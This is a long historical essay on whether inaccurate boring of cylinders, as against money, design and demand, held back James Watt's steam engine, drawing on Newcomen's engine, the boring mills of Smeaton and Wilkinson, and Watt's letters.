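# Precision boring, machine tools and the steam engine: did accuracy in manufacture hold steam power back, and what is the equivalent in chipmaking?

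## Why a steam engine's cylinder had to be round

The first steam engine to sell in numbers was the atmospheric engine, which the English inventor Thomas Newcomen set to work in 1712 to pump water out of a Staffordshire mine. In 1765 James Watt, who made and repaired scientific instruments for the University of Glasgow, worked out how to pump the same water with far less coal, but no customer had one of his engines running until 1776. He had the most trouble with the cylinder, a wide metal tube, and the piston that had to slide up and down inside it without letting air or steam past. Historians disagree about whether the difficulty of making such parts accurately held steam power back, or something else did. People who study computer chips now ask much the same question, because the machines that print circuits on silicon rely on extremely accurate mirrors and positioning.

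### Newcomen's engine, stroke by stroke

A Newcomen engine was the size of a house. National Museums Scotland's *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain's industrial revolution* describes a surviving engine that stands 9.5 metres high and weighs 20 tonnes. A heavy beam rocked like a seesaw on top of a thick wall. The rods of the mine pump hung from the beam's outer end, and a chain from its inner end held the piston, a thick iron disc, inside an upright cylinder with no lid.

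Each cycle began with the piston at the bottom of the cylinder, when a valve opened and let in steam from the boiler underneath it. The steam was barely above the pressure of the air, so it did almost no pushing. The pump rods outweighed the piston and pulled it up, and Rolt and Allen (1977), in *The Steam Engine of Thomas Newcomen*, add that the rising piston helped to draw steam out of the boiler. At the top of the stroke the steam valve closed and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. Steam fills well over 1,600 times the space of the water it came from, so when it turned back into water it left a partial vacuum. The air above the piston, pressing with nearly 15 pounds on every square inch, then pushed it down, and the far end of the beam lifted the pump rods and the water. The next charge of steam blew the spent water out through one pipe and any stray air out through another.

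The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* gives the 1712 engine a cylinder 21 inches across and a rate of 12 strokes a minute, each raising 10 gallons of water 153 feet. That is about five and a half horsepower.

The quality of the vacuum depended partly on how fast the engine ran. Newcomen at first expected a useful pressure of about 9½ pounds per square inch. His early engines paused between strokes while the boiler caught up, and partly because they were so slow, they reached a high vacuum and could work a load of up to 9 pounds. Rolt and Allen explain that with better boilers the engines ran at twelve or fifteen strokes a minute instead of six, which gave the cylinder less time to cool and weakened the vacuum. Builders settled for about 7 pounds because the faster engines pumped more water per hour.

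Newcomen's pistons did not fit their cylinders well. He had no machine to cut the inside of a brass cylinder, so workmen smoothed it by hand. He closed the gap with piston packing, a soft material between the piston and the cylinder wall. At first this was a leather disc with its edge turned up. On some later engines it was hemp, rammed into a groove around the piston and held down with weights. A small pipe kept a layer of water on top of the packing.

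A steam engine's cylinder had to be round, straight and the same width from end to end because the piston had a fixed shape and had to travel its whole length. If a cylinder is oval at one height and circular at another, or wider in the middle than at the ends, a piston that just clears the tightest place leaves gaps elsewhere. A gap of a tenth of an inch all the way round a 50-inch piston, the size used in one of Watt's first commercial engines, has an area of nearly 16 square inches.

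Writers differ on how well the water on top of the piston made up for a rough cylinder. The Victorian biographer Samuel Smiles, in *Lives of Boulton and Watt*, wrote that it filled the spaces between piston and cylinder well enough. Rolt and Allen think it was there to keep the hemp soft, and that it could not have sealed a badly irregular bore, because so much water would have leaked through that it condensed the incoming steam. The evidence favours them. The engineer John Smeaton compared engines on Tyneside and found a 60-inch engine giving some three horsepower more than a 75-inch one. The Hopkin Thomas Project attributes this largely to poor workmanship, which left pistons slack in some cylinders and tight in others, though badly set valves and fires and too much water on top of the piston also contributed. Newcomen's engine could therefore run with a rough cylinder, but it lost power.

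A little leakage did little harm because the cylinder had to be cooled at every stroke anyway, and cold water trickling past the piston helped the jet condense the steam. According to one old story, Newcomen got the idea for the jet when an engine suddenly ran fast and he found a hole in the piston that was letting the sealing water through.

### What Watt changed

In the winter of 1763–64 Watt had to repair a small teaching model of a Newcomen engine that stopped after a few strokes. Muirhead's *The Life Of James Watt* prints Watt's own account of what followed. The model's boiler looked large enough but could not supply enough steam, and Watt reasoned that a small cylinder condenses a larger share of its steam than a large one because it has more wall for its volume. He then built a boiler that showed how much water had turned to steam, and found that each stroke used several times as much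 steam as the cylinder could hold. Most of the steam was reheating metal that the jet of cold water had just chilled. Smiles put the loss at nearly four-fifths.

Using less cold water did not solve the problem, because water boils at a lower temperature when the pressure on it drops. In a cylinder left at 150 °F, the water inside gives off vapour at close to 4 pounds per square inch, which pushes back against the piston. Watt held in *History of the origin of Mr Watt's improvements on the steam-engine* that a vacuum required cooling the cylinder and everything in it below 100 °F at each stroke. But to avoid wasting steam, the cylinder had to stay at 212 °F, the temperature of the steam, so a single vessel could not meet both requirements.

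Watt's answer was to condense the steam in a second vessel, the separate condenser. If a pipe joined the hot cylinder to a vessel with no air in it, steam would rush across until the pressures were equal. If cold water kept that vessel cold, steam would keep rushing in and condensing until hardly any remained. The condenser would soon fill with water, and with air that came in dissolved in the water or through leaks, so Watt added a pump, which he called the air pump, to draw out both. Next he noticed that cold air following the piston down an open cylinder would chill the walls. He therefore put a lid on the cylinder, with a snug hole for the piston rod, and let steam instead of air press on the piston from above. He also wanted a jacket full of steam around the whole cylinder.

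Michigan State University's *Watt Atmospheric Engine Description* follows one cycle of a 1796 engine, now in the Henry Ford Museum in Michigan, with a cylinder 46 inches wide and a stroke of 8 feet. The pump side is again heavier and pulls the piston up. As the piston rises, one open valve lets steam flow from the space above it to the space below, with equal pressure on both faces. No new steam enters. At the top, pegs on a moving rod trip three levers, which close this valve and open two others, one from the boiler to the space above the piston and one from the space below it to the condenser. The steam below rushes out and condenses in a jet of cold water. Boiler steam, at about atmospheric pressure, pushes the piston down into the vacuum. The cylinder stays hot throughout.

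Watt tried the principle at once on a brass syringe ten inches long, of the kind anatomists used for injections, with a condenser of thin tin pipes. The model lifted about 18 pounds.

### Why the water had to go

A syringe is small, but a mine engine needed a cylinder several feet wide, and Watt could no longer seal the piston with water as Newcomen's builders had. He explains in *The Life Of James Watt* that any water that got past the piston into a hot cylinder under vacuum would boil, which would spoil the vacuum and draw heat out of the metal. In another experiment, he found that steam could bring about six times its own weight of cold well water to boiling point as it condensed. Each pound of leaked water that boiled away would therefore take as much heat from the cylinder as is needed to bring about six pounds of cold water to the boil.

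Removing the lid would not have helped, since water dripping into the hot space below would still have turned to steam. Watt's 1769 patent, as quoted in *All About Engines*, rules out letting water or anything else colder than steam touch the cylinder while the engine runs. He proposed sealing the piston with wax, tallow or other grease instead. Grease seals a narrow gap much better than a wide one.

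Watt's engine tolerated leaks better than Newcomen's in one respect. Air that leaks into a Newcomen cylinder does not condense, so it spoils the vacuum until the next charge of steam blows it out. In Watt's engine, steam leaks past the piston instead, and the condenser turns it back into water. The leak therefore wastes coal more than it reduces power, because the boiler has to make steam that does no work. That waste still mattered, because people bought the engine to save coal.

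It is unclear how close a fit Watt needed. According to the historical essay *James Watt, Instrument Maker*, the economist F. M. Scherer argued that the design could probably have worked with Newcomen's kind of seal if Watt had been less of a perfectionist. Such an engine would have burned less coal than a Newcomen engine but more than the one Watt finally sold. Builders made something similar by fitting some atmospheric engines with a "pickle-pot", a chamber below the cylinder that took the cold jet, but The Hopkin Thomas Project rates it as not very efficient. Scherer's point seems right but limited, because a rough cylinder ruled out most of the saving, though perhaps not all of it. Watt's engine at the Wheal Busy copper mine in Cornwall did its work for a third of the fuel cost of a traditional engine, and a saving that large did depend on a close fit.

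*Accuracy* is how close a part comes to its intended shape or size. *Tolerance* is the largest error at which the part still does its job. The same cylinder could be within tolerance for Newcomen's engine but useless in Watt's, because Watt's design required a smaller error. Hand smoothing could not reliably achieve that on a tube several feet across. The alternative was a *machine tool*, a powered machine that shapes metal or other rigid material by guiding the cutter or the work along a fixed path. The result then depends mostly on how accurate the path is, rather than on the worker's arm and eye.

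### What could have held steam power back

Steam engines helped to make more steam engines. Pumping engines let miners reach deeper coal, which heated boilers and ironworks, and the ironworks cast cylinders and machine parts for more and better engines. One of Watt's first engines drained a colliery near Birmingham, and another blew air into the furnaces of John Wilkinson, the ironmaster whose boring machine had shaped Watt's cylinders. A modest improvement at any step can grow, because each round builds on the last, but a shortage of one input can slow the whole cycle.

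Economists call an input a *bottleneck* when adding more of it raises output but adding more of anything else does not. If accurately round cylinders were Watt's bottleneck, a second loan or a better condenser would have helped him very little.

People have proposed several bottlenecks for steam power. One view is that Watt lacked accurate tools, and his engine had to wait for Wilkinson's machine. Others say the shortage was of ideas and money, since Watt had a sound principle but neither the funds nor the time to turn it into a finished design. Smiles complained that the workmen in Glasgow were blacksmiths and tinners with no experience of such work, which suggests a shortage of skilled labour. Demand may also have been weak, if few owners had much use for an engine whose chief merit was that it saved coal.

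We can check each of these against the historical record. If accuracy was the bottleneck, extra money and better designs should have helped Watt little until he had an accurate cylinder, and the engine should have worked soon after he got one, without much else changing. Buyers should already have been waiting, and engine builders should have been willing to pay well for a good bore. Once good bores were plentiful, some other shortage should have become the bottleneck.

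Lira's *Brief History of the Steam Engine* calls the making of a large, well-fitting piston and cylinder the greatest obstacle Watt faced, and adds that the technology improved at about the time he found the backing of the Birmingham manufacturer Matthew Boulton. Because accuracy and capital arrived together, the date at which the engine began to work does not by itself show which of them had held the engine back.

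Places with access to the same technology chose different engines. In Cornwall, where coal was expensive, Watt's engines had almost entirely replaced Newcomen's by 1780, according to *James Watt, Instrument Maker*. Caprington Colliery in Ayrshire ordered a new Newcomen engine in 1811, more than thirty years after Wilkinson bored his first cylinder for Watt, and used it for ninety years. National Museums Scotland suggests that the owners had plenty of coal and cared less about efficiency. If so, more accurate boring would not have persuaded them to buy a Watt engine.

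## The view that Watt's engine waited for Wilkinson's boring machine

Historians have proposed several bottlenecks for steam power, and the lack of an accurate cylinder is the most widely accepted. Roe (1916), in *English and American Tool Builders*, argued that banks had supplied the capital and Watt the source of power, but that neither the engine nor the machinery it drove was possible until machine tools could cut metal accurately and cheaply. Smiles had argued earlier that Watt's principles were sound and that only the workmanship failed him. The Science Museum in London owns a cast-iron boring bar that reputedly came from Wilkinson's works at Bersham, near Wrexham in north Wales. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry *Cast iron boring bar and boring head* states that Boulton and Watt's success "depended entirely" on keeping steam from leaking between the piston and the cylinder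 wall.

The case for this view is that Watt could do precise work on a small scale, but nobody in Scotland could make him a full-size cylinder that was properly round. In the early 1770s he built a screw that could mark an inch of glass into 1,000 tolerably equal parts, according to a letter to a friend printed in *The Life Of James Watt*. Wilkinson bored him such a cylinder in 1775, and a year later Watt had engines at work for paying customers.

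Boulton and Watt's conduct also supports this view. They let customers buy the boiler, piston and rods from anyone but insisted on a cylinder from Wilkinson, who cast and bored all the firm's cylinders for several years. They probably would not have tied customers to one founder if others could do the work. In 1776, with orders arriving from mines and distilleries, Boulton warned that the firm would miss its harvest "if Mr. Wilkinson don't bustle a little", though in the same sentence he told his own works to hurry.

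Smeaton, who designed boring machinery, reportedly admired Watt's engine but predicted that it would never come into general use because nobody could make its parts precisely enough. The story comes from a speech Boulton's son gave in 1824, some fifty years after the event, so its wording deserves little weight. Smeaton's doubt is easy to believe, though, given what he knew of the machines then in use.

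### Boring a cylinder before 1775

*Boring* means enlarging an existing hole and making it round and straight. Founders cast cylinders hollow, but the castings came out of the mould rough and often a little crooked, so workmen had to even out the inside. *Early Boring Mills*, an article on Grace's Guide, a website about British industrial history, reports that very little evidence survives of how often they used a machine for this. They finished some cylinders entirely by hand, as Newcomen's workmen had.

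Founders who did use a machine probably adapted the ones they had for cannon. In 1734 Richard Ford of the Coalbrookdale Company in Shropshire ordered a new *boring bar*, the rod that carries the cutter through the hole, from a Bristol anchor smith. The company's earlier bars had kept breaking. He wanted this one made of wrought iron, 12 feet long, a full 3 inches thick and "as true as may be". Grace's Guide infers from Ford's insistence on a true bar that the cutter slid along it. If so, Coalbrookdale had part of Wilkinson's idea forty years before him, though its bar was a quarter as thick as his.

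The best-documented boring machine before Wilkinson's is the one Smeaton designed for the Carron ironworks near Falkirk. It dates from 1769, though some writers say 1760. The engineer John Farey, whose *Treatise on the Steam Engine* (1827) is the main source for most later accounts, gives 1769, as did the historian E. A. Forward in 1924. The earlier date may belong to an older mill at Carron, which was intended for cannon but occasionally used to bore a pump barrel or an engine cylinder. The cylinder that Carron made for Watt in 1766 must have been bored on the older mill, so it is not evidence about Smeaton's machine.

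In Smeaton's mill the bar was long, light and held only at the driven end, with a cutting head on the free end. Workmen fixed the cylinder to a truck on rails and pushed it over the turning head.

By the usual formula for a bending beam, ten feet of Ford's three-inch bar, gripped at one end, would droop nearly half an inch under its own weight, even without a cutter head. Smeaton therefore gave the head a support that moved along the inside of the cylinder. Roe thought this ingenious but pointed out that the surface it rested on was itself inaccurate. The cutter rose wherever the floor of the casting rose, so a bent casting came out smoother but still bent.

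The bar also bent slightly where the wall was thick, because the cutter had more metal to remove and met more resistance, and this left part of the bump in place. Farey wrote that the old method hardly ensured a circular cylinder and gave no certainty of a straight one, but that people thought it good enough for the old engines.

### The cylinders Watt tried

After the brass syringe, Watt wanted a cylinder six inches across and two feet long. According to Roe, nobody within Watt's reach could bore one satisfactorily, so he settled for one that smiths had hammered into shape. In November 1765 he sent drawings for a covered cylinder to John Roebuck, the founder of the Carron works and later his first partner. Carron made the best cylinder it could, but Smiles calls it "very ill-bored", and Watt eventually laid it aside as useless.

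In 1768 Watt had more success with a cylinder 7½ inches across. He first packed the piston with mercury, but it got into the cylinder and attacked the solder, so he replaced it with pasteboard baked in linseed oil and shaped like the leather on a pump piston. That May he reported a vacuum of 14 pounds per square inch, close to the full pressure of the air, so pasteboard could make the engine tight at this size.

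By March 1769 Watt was using a cast-iron cylinder of about eight inches. It was nearly an eighth of an inch wider at one end than the other, and it leaked more than his earlier tin cylinder. With a pump to keep whale oil flowing round the piston, the engine lifted 704 pounds. With a perfect vacuum it would have lifted about 740. He concluded that tin would make the best and cheapest cylinders.

Watt ran into serious trouble when he tried a larger engine. In September 1769 he started a trial engine with an 18-inch cylinder and a five-foot stroke in an outhouse behind Kinneil House, Roebuck's home near the Firth of Forth. The cylinder was the best Carron could produce, but part of it was oval, up to three-eighths of an inch wider one way than the other. Watt could not tell whether the mould, the boring tool or the handling had caused this. He wrapped the piston in cork, oiled rags, tow (loose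 hemp fibre), old hats, paper and horse dung, but steam and oil still escaped.

More packing would not have stopped the leak, because only part of the cylinder was oval. On every stroke, the packing had to spread in one direction and shrink in the other as it entered the oval part, then return to its original shape as it left. Watt proposed hammering the cylinder round over a wooden block and making later cylinders of copper, which would be easier to hammer into shape.

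Even so, the Kinneil trial was less of a failure than it appears in Smiles, where the cylinder is described as "almost useless". In *The Life Of James Watt*, Watt estimated that the engine would work easily with a load of 8 pounds per square inch and use no more than half the steam of a common engine, though he would not positively affirm it. If he was anywhere near right, an engine with a cylinder three-eighths of an inch out of round could already use less coal than Newcomen's, which is the point Scherer made about Watt's perfectionism.

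### Wilkinson's mill

The Science Museum Group's *Model, scale 1:12 of Bersham boring mill 1775* describes a model of Wilkinson's machine, built for the museum from a plan in Boulton and Watt's papers. According to this description, the plan shows the layout from above, but the model's heights and some of its details are informed guesses.

The workmen chained the cylinder down in a heavy timber cradle, where it stayed still during boring. An iron bar about 15 feet long and 12 inches thick ran through the cylinder and rested in a bearing at each end. There is no record of how the workmen got the cylinder onto the bar. The modelmakers assumed that they removed the outer bearing and slid the cylinder over the end.

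A water wheel turned the bar through a large gear wheel wedged onto its squared end. The cutter head fitted closely round the bar and turned with it, but could also slide along it. To make it slide, Wilkinson used a hollow bar with a slot along its side, and a rod inside the bar held the head through the slot. The rod's other end stuck out beyond the bar and joined a rack, a straight strip of metal with teeth. A crosspiece resting on two wooden beams stopped the rod from turning. A weighted lever kept pressure on a small gear wheel that meshed with the rack, and this drove the head steadily through the cylinder while the water wheel turned the bar.

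Roe adds that the men took two rough cuts and a finishing cut, and that the head advanced about a sixteenth of an inch for each turn of the bar. At that rate, a six-foot cylinder would need 1,152 turns for one cut and nearly 3,500 for all three.

The head now followed the bar rather than the casting. Farey called the bar "a sort of ruler" and wrote that the machine would bore a casting straight however crooked it was, provided there was enough metal to cut away. The accuracy of the bore depended on how straight the bar was and how closely the head fitted it.

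This worked only because the bar was stiff. A bar supported at both ends bends one-sixteenth as much as the same bar held at one end, when the same force pushes on each at its weakest point. Stiffness rises with the fourth power of thickness, so a bar twice as thick is sixteen times as stiff. The 12-inch bar at Bersham, with 15 feet between its bearings, would have sagged two or three hundredths of an inch in the middle under its own weight, compared with half an inch for Ford's bar, which was held at one end. The cutter's push would have bent the Bersham bar far less than its own weight did.

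Many accounts date this machine to 1774 because they confuse it with a method of making cannon that Wilkinson patented that year. The website History of Information lists the patent, number 1063, as "A New Method of Casting and Boring Iron Guns or Cannon". The founder cast the gun solid, then rotated it while a cutting tool that did not rotate advanced into it. This made a round hole centred on the gun's axis of rotation. Grace's Guide credits Johan Maritz with boring solid-cast cannon in a similar way in 1715, so the idea was not wholly new.

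In the cylinder mill, by contrast, the cylinder stayed still and the bar turned. The founder had already cast the cylinder hollow and open at both ends, so the bar could pass through it to a second bearing, which is impossible in a cannon because the breech is closed. Wilkinson's experience with guns surely helped him, but the patent did not describe the machine that bored Watt's cylinders. The museum dates that machine to 1775. Roe puts the idea in 1774 but agrees that the first cylinder for Boulton and Watt came in 1775.

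### The shilling and the sixpence

People usually judge how well the machine worked by two remarks about coins. Boulton made the better-known one, though popular accounts often credit it to Watt. He wrote in 1776 that Wilkinson had bored the firm several cylinders "almost without error", and that the 50-inch cylinder at Tipton, near Birmingham, was nowhere out by as much as the thickness of an old shilling. Roe took the passage from Farey.

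In a 1776 letter to Smeaton, Watt praised Wilkinson's boring machine of 1775 and promised that a 72-inch cylinder would be out of true by no more than the thickness of a thin sixpence at its worst point.

We can work out both thicknesses from the coins' weights and widths. The Royal Mint made 62 shillings from a troy pound of sterling silver, so a new shilling weighed about 6 grams. It was an inch wide, which gives an average thickness of about 0.045 inch. A sixpence had half as much silver and was about 0.8 inch wide, so its average thickness was a little over 0.03 inch. Worn coins would be thinner. Some modern retellings give the shilling's thickness as a tenth of an inch, about twice this estimate.

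By that measure, the Tipton cylinder was out by less than one part in 1,100 of its width, compared with one part in 48 for the Kinneil cylinder.

Boulton was describing a finished cylinder, but he was also selling engines, and Watt was promising accuracy in a cylinder of a size few had attempted, so neither remark is a measurement in the modern sense. It is also unclear whether they meant an error in the diameter or in the radius, which would differ by a factor of two. According to Roe, the measuring tools of the day were calipers and a wooden rule, so a coin was probably about the finest gauge available in a foundry. Still, the two men give similar figures, and an error several times larger would have been obvious to the workmen who packed the piston.

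### How much steam the gap would pass

A 50-inch piston has a circumference of about 157 inches (50 × π). A gap of 0.05 inch, roughly the thickness of a shilling, all the way round between the piston and the cylinder wall leaves an opening of about 8 square inches (157 × 0.05). A gap of three-eighths of an inch leaves about 59 square inches.

As a rule of thumb, the flow of steam into a vacuum, in pounds per second, is the pressure in pounds per square inch times the area of the hole in square inches, divided by 70. If the piston had no packing, steam at 15 pounds per square inch would escape through the 8-square-inch opening at about 1.7 pounds a second, or about 3½ pounds over a two-second downstroke. Filling a 50-inch cylinder with an 8-foot stroke takes only about 4 pounds, so even in Wilkinson's cylinder a bare piston would have wasted nearly as much steam as it used. With the larger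 gap, the loss would be about 25 pounds a stroke, six times what the engine needed, and no reasonable boiler could have kept up.

Real pistons had packing, so these areas measure how much the packing had to fill. Wilkinson's machine made the gap small enough for greased hemp to fill. In an accurately bored cylinder the hemp soon formed a hard, close-fitting ring, and when it wore, the engine's keeper could tighten the screws that squeezed it outwards. In the earlier, rougher cylinders the tallow on the packing disappeared quickly and left the piston dry. Watt thickened the tallow with black lead to make it last, but found that the black lead wore the cylinder.

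The calculation also assumes an even gap, which makes the rough cylinder look better in one way and worse in another. An even gap is easy to correct, because the founder can cast a wider piston. But the three-eighths of an inch at Kinneil was the difference between the cylinder's longest and shortest diameters, so a round 18-inch piston would leave an opening of only about 5 square inches. If the gap had been three-eighths of an inch all round, the opening would have been over 21 square inches.

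A gap of a given width also matters less in a larger engine, because a piston's circumference grows in proportion to its diameter, while its area, and so its power, grows with the square of the diameter. The same 0.05-inch gap is about 1.1 per cent of the area of an 18-inch piston and 0.4 per cent of a 50-inch one. A large engine can therefore tolerate a larger error, which founders needed because large castings were harder to make accurately.

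### Copying the machine

Other founders copied Wilkinson's principle, and some improved on it by replacing the rack with a screw driven by gears. After the Bersham works closed in 1795, Boulton and Watt equipped their own Soho Foundry near Birmingham with a boring mill. They found copying difficult, even though they had Peter Ewart, one of the ablest engineers of the day, to design the mill, and twenty years' experience of what a good cylinder looked like.

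Grace's Guide, which uses drawings and records of the works, reports that Ewart wanted to bore the cylinder upright because a heavy cylinder lying on its side sags out of round. The chains that hold it down distort it further, so it can change shape when the engine builders set it upright. The boring bar also sags, and metal shavings collect at the bottom of the bore. Watt rejected the plan and asked for a horizontal machine like Wilkinson's.

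The new mill vibrated when it first ran on 1 December 1796. A 16-horsepower steam engine drove it and other machine tools through a complicated set of shafts and gears. The engineers replaced a pair of ordinary gears with a worm drive, in which a screw turns a toothed wheel. William Murdoch, one of the firm's leading engineers, favoured this arrangement. It helped, but not enough, so they replaced some of the other gears with belts. Murdoch altered the mill again at the end of 1798. A larger bar arrived in the middle of 1799, and the firm gave the big mill its own 3-horsepower engine.

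The rebuilt mill began its first job, a 64-inch cylinder, in October 1799, nearly three years after the first trial. The job took 27½ days. At that rate, one bar running nonstop could finish about thirteen such cylinders a year.

The difficulties at Soho support the accuracy view in one respect. Everyone at the firm understood the principle, and they had money and plenty of demand, but they still needed three years to build a machine that worked properly. Most of their trouble was with the drive rather than the bar, but a shaky drive also spoils a cut. The 27½ days measure how slowly a small engine could cut that much iron, so they are evidence of how many cylinders the machine could make, not of how accurate the cylinders were.

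### The engine that ran before the mill

Watt's engine ran before Wilkinson bored a cylinder for it. Boulton took over Roebuck's share in 1773, and Watt sent the Kinneil engine to Boulton's works at Soho. By November 1774 Watt could report that the engine was going, and in December he told his father that it worked "much better than any other that has yet been made".

Sources disagree about which cylinder the engine had. *The Life Of James Watt* says it was the one that Carron had made in 1766, "not very truly bored". Boulton, in a statement that Smiles quotes, said that the cylinder was solid grain tin and that the whole engine came from Scotland. Boulton is the better witness because he had bought the engine and kept it at his own works. Neither cylinder was Wilkinson's. Smiles attributes the improvement to the greater skill of the workmen at Soho.

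This does not show that a good bore was unnecessary. The evidence comes from one experimental engine, Watt gave his father no coal figures, and tin is too soft for a 50-inch cylinder working day and night at a mine. Early in 1775 Boulton asked Wilkinson for a better cylinder, which suggests he did not mean to rely on tin.

Wilkinson's cylinder was 18 inches across, an inch thick and weighed half a ton. Watt found it "tolerably true", but not perfect. He put a two-inch brass hoop round the piston to reduce friction and sealed it with hat felt, papier mâché, grease and black lead. A bottle of oil dripped through the felt, and an iron weight on top kept it all in place. The bore seems not to have been the only obstacle, because the engine still went "marvellously bad", in Watt's words. It made eight strokes a minute, and stopped when a workman named Joseph tried to mend it.

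The valves were repaired next, and the engine then made 500 strokes on about two hundredweight of coal. A month or two later, with better condensation and the same cylinder, it made 2,000 strokes on one hundredweight, or eight times as many for the same amount of coal. The letters do not record whether the load stayed the same, so the true gain may have been smaller. Even so, much of the difference between a poor engine and a good one in 1775 had nothing to do with boring.

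The mill's date is also evidence. Roe writes that Wilkinson "fortunately" hit on his idea in time, as if the tool had turned up by chance, but *The Life Of James Watt* says he probably built the machine because he expected a great demand for cylinders bored exactly true. A good ironworks of 1765 could have made every part of the machine, which included a water wheel, timber cradles, chains, gears and a thick cast-iron bar.

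Boulton saw the difficulty in 1769, when he first considered joining Watt. He wrote that the engine would need "very accurate workmanship", and that the tools for it would not be worth buying for a single engine. In a letter of February 1776, printed in full on the website Revolutionary Players, he asked Watt to have Wilkinson cast and bore a dozen cylinders, from 12 to 50 inches across. With those in stock, he reckoned, the firm could turn out an engine in two or three weeks. So the lack of accurate cylinders did hold Watt back, but it probably lasted as long as it did because nobody before Boulton had been ready to buy them by the dozen.

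## The view that Watt lacked money, time and a finished design

People who doubt that boring was the bottleneck point out that Boulton could order cylinders by the dozen in 1776, while for most of the previous ten years Watt could not afford repeated attempts at making one. They argue that the separate condenser was a late idea, and that once Watt had it he lacked the money and free time to turn it into a working design.

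### Fifty-three years without the idea

Newcomen set his engine to work in 1712, and Watt thought of the separate condenser in May 1765. Between those dates mine owners could buy cylinders good enough for an atmospheric engine. Falkirk Local History's *Watt's Cottage* lists five Newcomen engines that Watt himself built with the millwright Robert Mackell between 1765 and 1768, one with a 45-inch cylinder. A better boring mill in 1730 would have made Newcomen engines somewhat stronger, but it would not have produced Watt's engine, because nobody had yet thought of the separate condenser.

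Capable people were looking for a better engine and did not think of Watt's. In 1766 Boulton, who had not yet met Watt, wanted a pumping engine for Soho, where he paid five to eight guineas a week for horses to help the water wheel through dry summers. He built a model and sent it to Benjamin Franklin in London. According to Smiles, he asked Franklin whether the cold water should enter at the top or the bottom of the steam vessel. Franklin replied that experiments would decide, and suggested burning the smoke to save fuel. Neither man proposed condensing the steam outside that vessel.

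Two years later Joseph Hately, who looked after Roebuck's pumping engines, patented a double cylinder with cold water between the walls to keep the inside as cool as possible. The design would have strengthened the vacuum but used far more steam. Falkirk Local History raises the possibility that Hately had seen the steam jacket on Watt's engine and misunderstood it.

Watt played down his achievement, saying it was "no great effort of mind" to see that fuel limited the engine, according to a chapter of Smiles's biography reprinted in Minor Victorian Writers' *Boulton and Watt (II.)*. But someone still had to find out where the fuel went. Watt tested a Newcomen engine with a 32-inch cylinder at one of Roebuck's mines and found that each stroke took about 126 cubic feet of steam, although the cylinder held less than 29. The rest went into reheating the metal. He needed to know only how fast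 the boiler turned water into steam, so an engine owner could probably have made the same measurement decades earlier.

Watt also denied that he owed the idea for the condenser to a scientific theory. His friend the chemist Joseph Black had discovered that water takes in a lot of heat as it turns to steam without becoming any hotter, and many writers traced the condenser to this "latent heat". Watt called that an error. He had noticed for himself how much cold water a little steam could heat, and Black explained the reason afterwards. If Watt was right, the idea did not depend on the science of the 1760s, just as it did not depend on better boring.

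The argument is strong for the years before 1765, but it does not explain why the first customer waited until 1776.

### From the idea to the first sale

The dates below come mostly from the letters in *The Life Of James Watt*.

| Dates | What happened | Main reason for delay |
|---|---|---|
| May–October 1765 | Watt has the idea and builds small models in Glasgow | A leaking piston |
| November 1765–spring 1766 | Carron makes a 24-inch cylinder for an engine at Kinneil | The cylinder, too badly bored to use |
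| 1766–67 | Watt stops his engine trials | Roebuck's money troubles; Watt's surveying and Newcomen engines |
| January–May 1768 | A 7½-inch model runs well | Small faults in the piston and condenser |
| August 1768–April 1769 | Watt obtains the patent (5 January 1769) and lodges its specification | Travel to London; more changes to the condenser |
| September 1769–early 1770 | The 18-inch engine at Kinneil disappoints twice | The cylinder, and possibly the condenser |
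| 1770–72 | The engine stands idle | Money; Watt's canal work |
| 1773–May 1774 | Boulton takes over Roebuck's share; the engine, and later Watt, go to Soho | A canal survey in the Highlands; the death of Watt's wife |
| November 1774 | The engine runs well at Soho | |
| May 1775 | Parliament gives Watt sole rights to the engine until 1800 | |
| Early 1776 | The first customer's engine starts work | |

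As far as the letters show, Watt ran no engine of his own design for about six of the nine and a half years between May 1765 and November 1774. Both long stoppages began just after a bad cylinder, which fits the view that inaccurate manufacture held him back. But Carron had taken only about five months to supply the first cylinder, so someone with money could have ordered another. A bad cylinder does not by itself explain one stoppage of nearly two years and another of four.

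### A design that kept changing

A good cylinder in 1766 would probably not have given Watt a working engine. According to Falkirk Local History, the published drawing of the 24-inch engine shows no mechanism for working the valves or the pump, and leaves parts of the condenser unexplained. Watt did not add self-acting valves until 1768, when he fitted them to the model.

The condenser gave Watt the most work. It had to condense a cylinderful of steam within a second or two on every stroke. At first he wanted the steam to condense on thin metal with cold water on the other side, so the condenser needed a large surface in a small space. He began with narrow pipes. Late in 1765 he changed to sixteen double plates, each a foot square and set half an inch apart, which he reckoned would replace 900 pipes an eighth of an inch wide. In February 1769 he was using one pipe inside another. He then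 tried pumps with almost no friction, but gave them up because air collected in them. By that autumn he had designed a condenser with two sets of eight upright pipes.

Watt thought these arrangements were slow partly because warm water left at the bottom of a condenser would boil as soon as the pressure fell, and the vapour would then have to condense again. He suspected that this had happened in an earlier condenser and had "concurred with other devils to plague me". The letter suggests that he had other troubles at Kinneil besides the cylinder.

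Watt thought of using a jet of cold water on the day in 1765 when he had the idea of a separate condenser, but he then spent years on alternatives that he later dropped. The engines he eventually sold, such as the one of 1796, sprayed cold water straight into the condenser.

Roebuck lost patience with the changes. In October 1768 he told Watt, "You are letting the most active part of your life insensibly glide away," and asked him to stop improving his ideas and build a full-size engine from them as they stood. Watt's letters show that he resisted because he wanted to be sure of the principle on a model before anyone paid for a large engine.

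The model did show that the principle worked. In May 1768 it made about twenty strokes a minute while the boiler lost 300 cubic inches of water an hour, or a quarter of a cubic inch per stroke. The cylinder held 504 cubic inches of steam, which takes roughly 0.3 cubic inch of water to make at atmospheric pressure. Allowing for rough measurement, the model used about as much steam per stroke as its cylinder held, while the Newcomen engine at Roebuck's mine used more than four times what its cylinder held.

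By the spring of 1768 Watt had a small engine that did what he had promised. The claim that he lacked a finished design can therefore only refer to a large engine, which also needed a large cylinder.

### Too little money and too little time

Watt ran up his first debts as an instrument maker with a shop and a family to support. In 1767 Roebuck took on £1,000 of them and promised to pay for the patent and further experiments in return for two-thirds of the invention. The £1,000 was five years' pay at the salary Watt later earned as a canal engineer.

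Roebuck could not keep the rest of the bargain because he had put his fortune into coal mines near Kinneil, which kept flooding. Black lent Watt most of the money for the patent, and Watt paid for nearly everything else himself. The Kinneil engine alone cost about £200.

After the second disappointing trial, early in 1770, Watt took charge of building the Monkland Canal, which was to bring coal to Glasgow. The job paid £200 a year and took three or four days of most weeks, and he had about 150 men to oversee. Smiles quotes his explanation that he had a wife and children and no settled way of providing for them. Watt also told a friend that "of all things in life, there is nothing more foolish than inventing".

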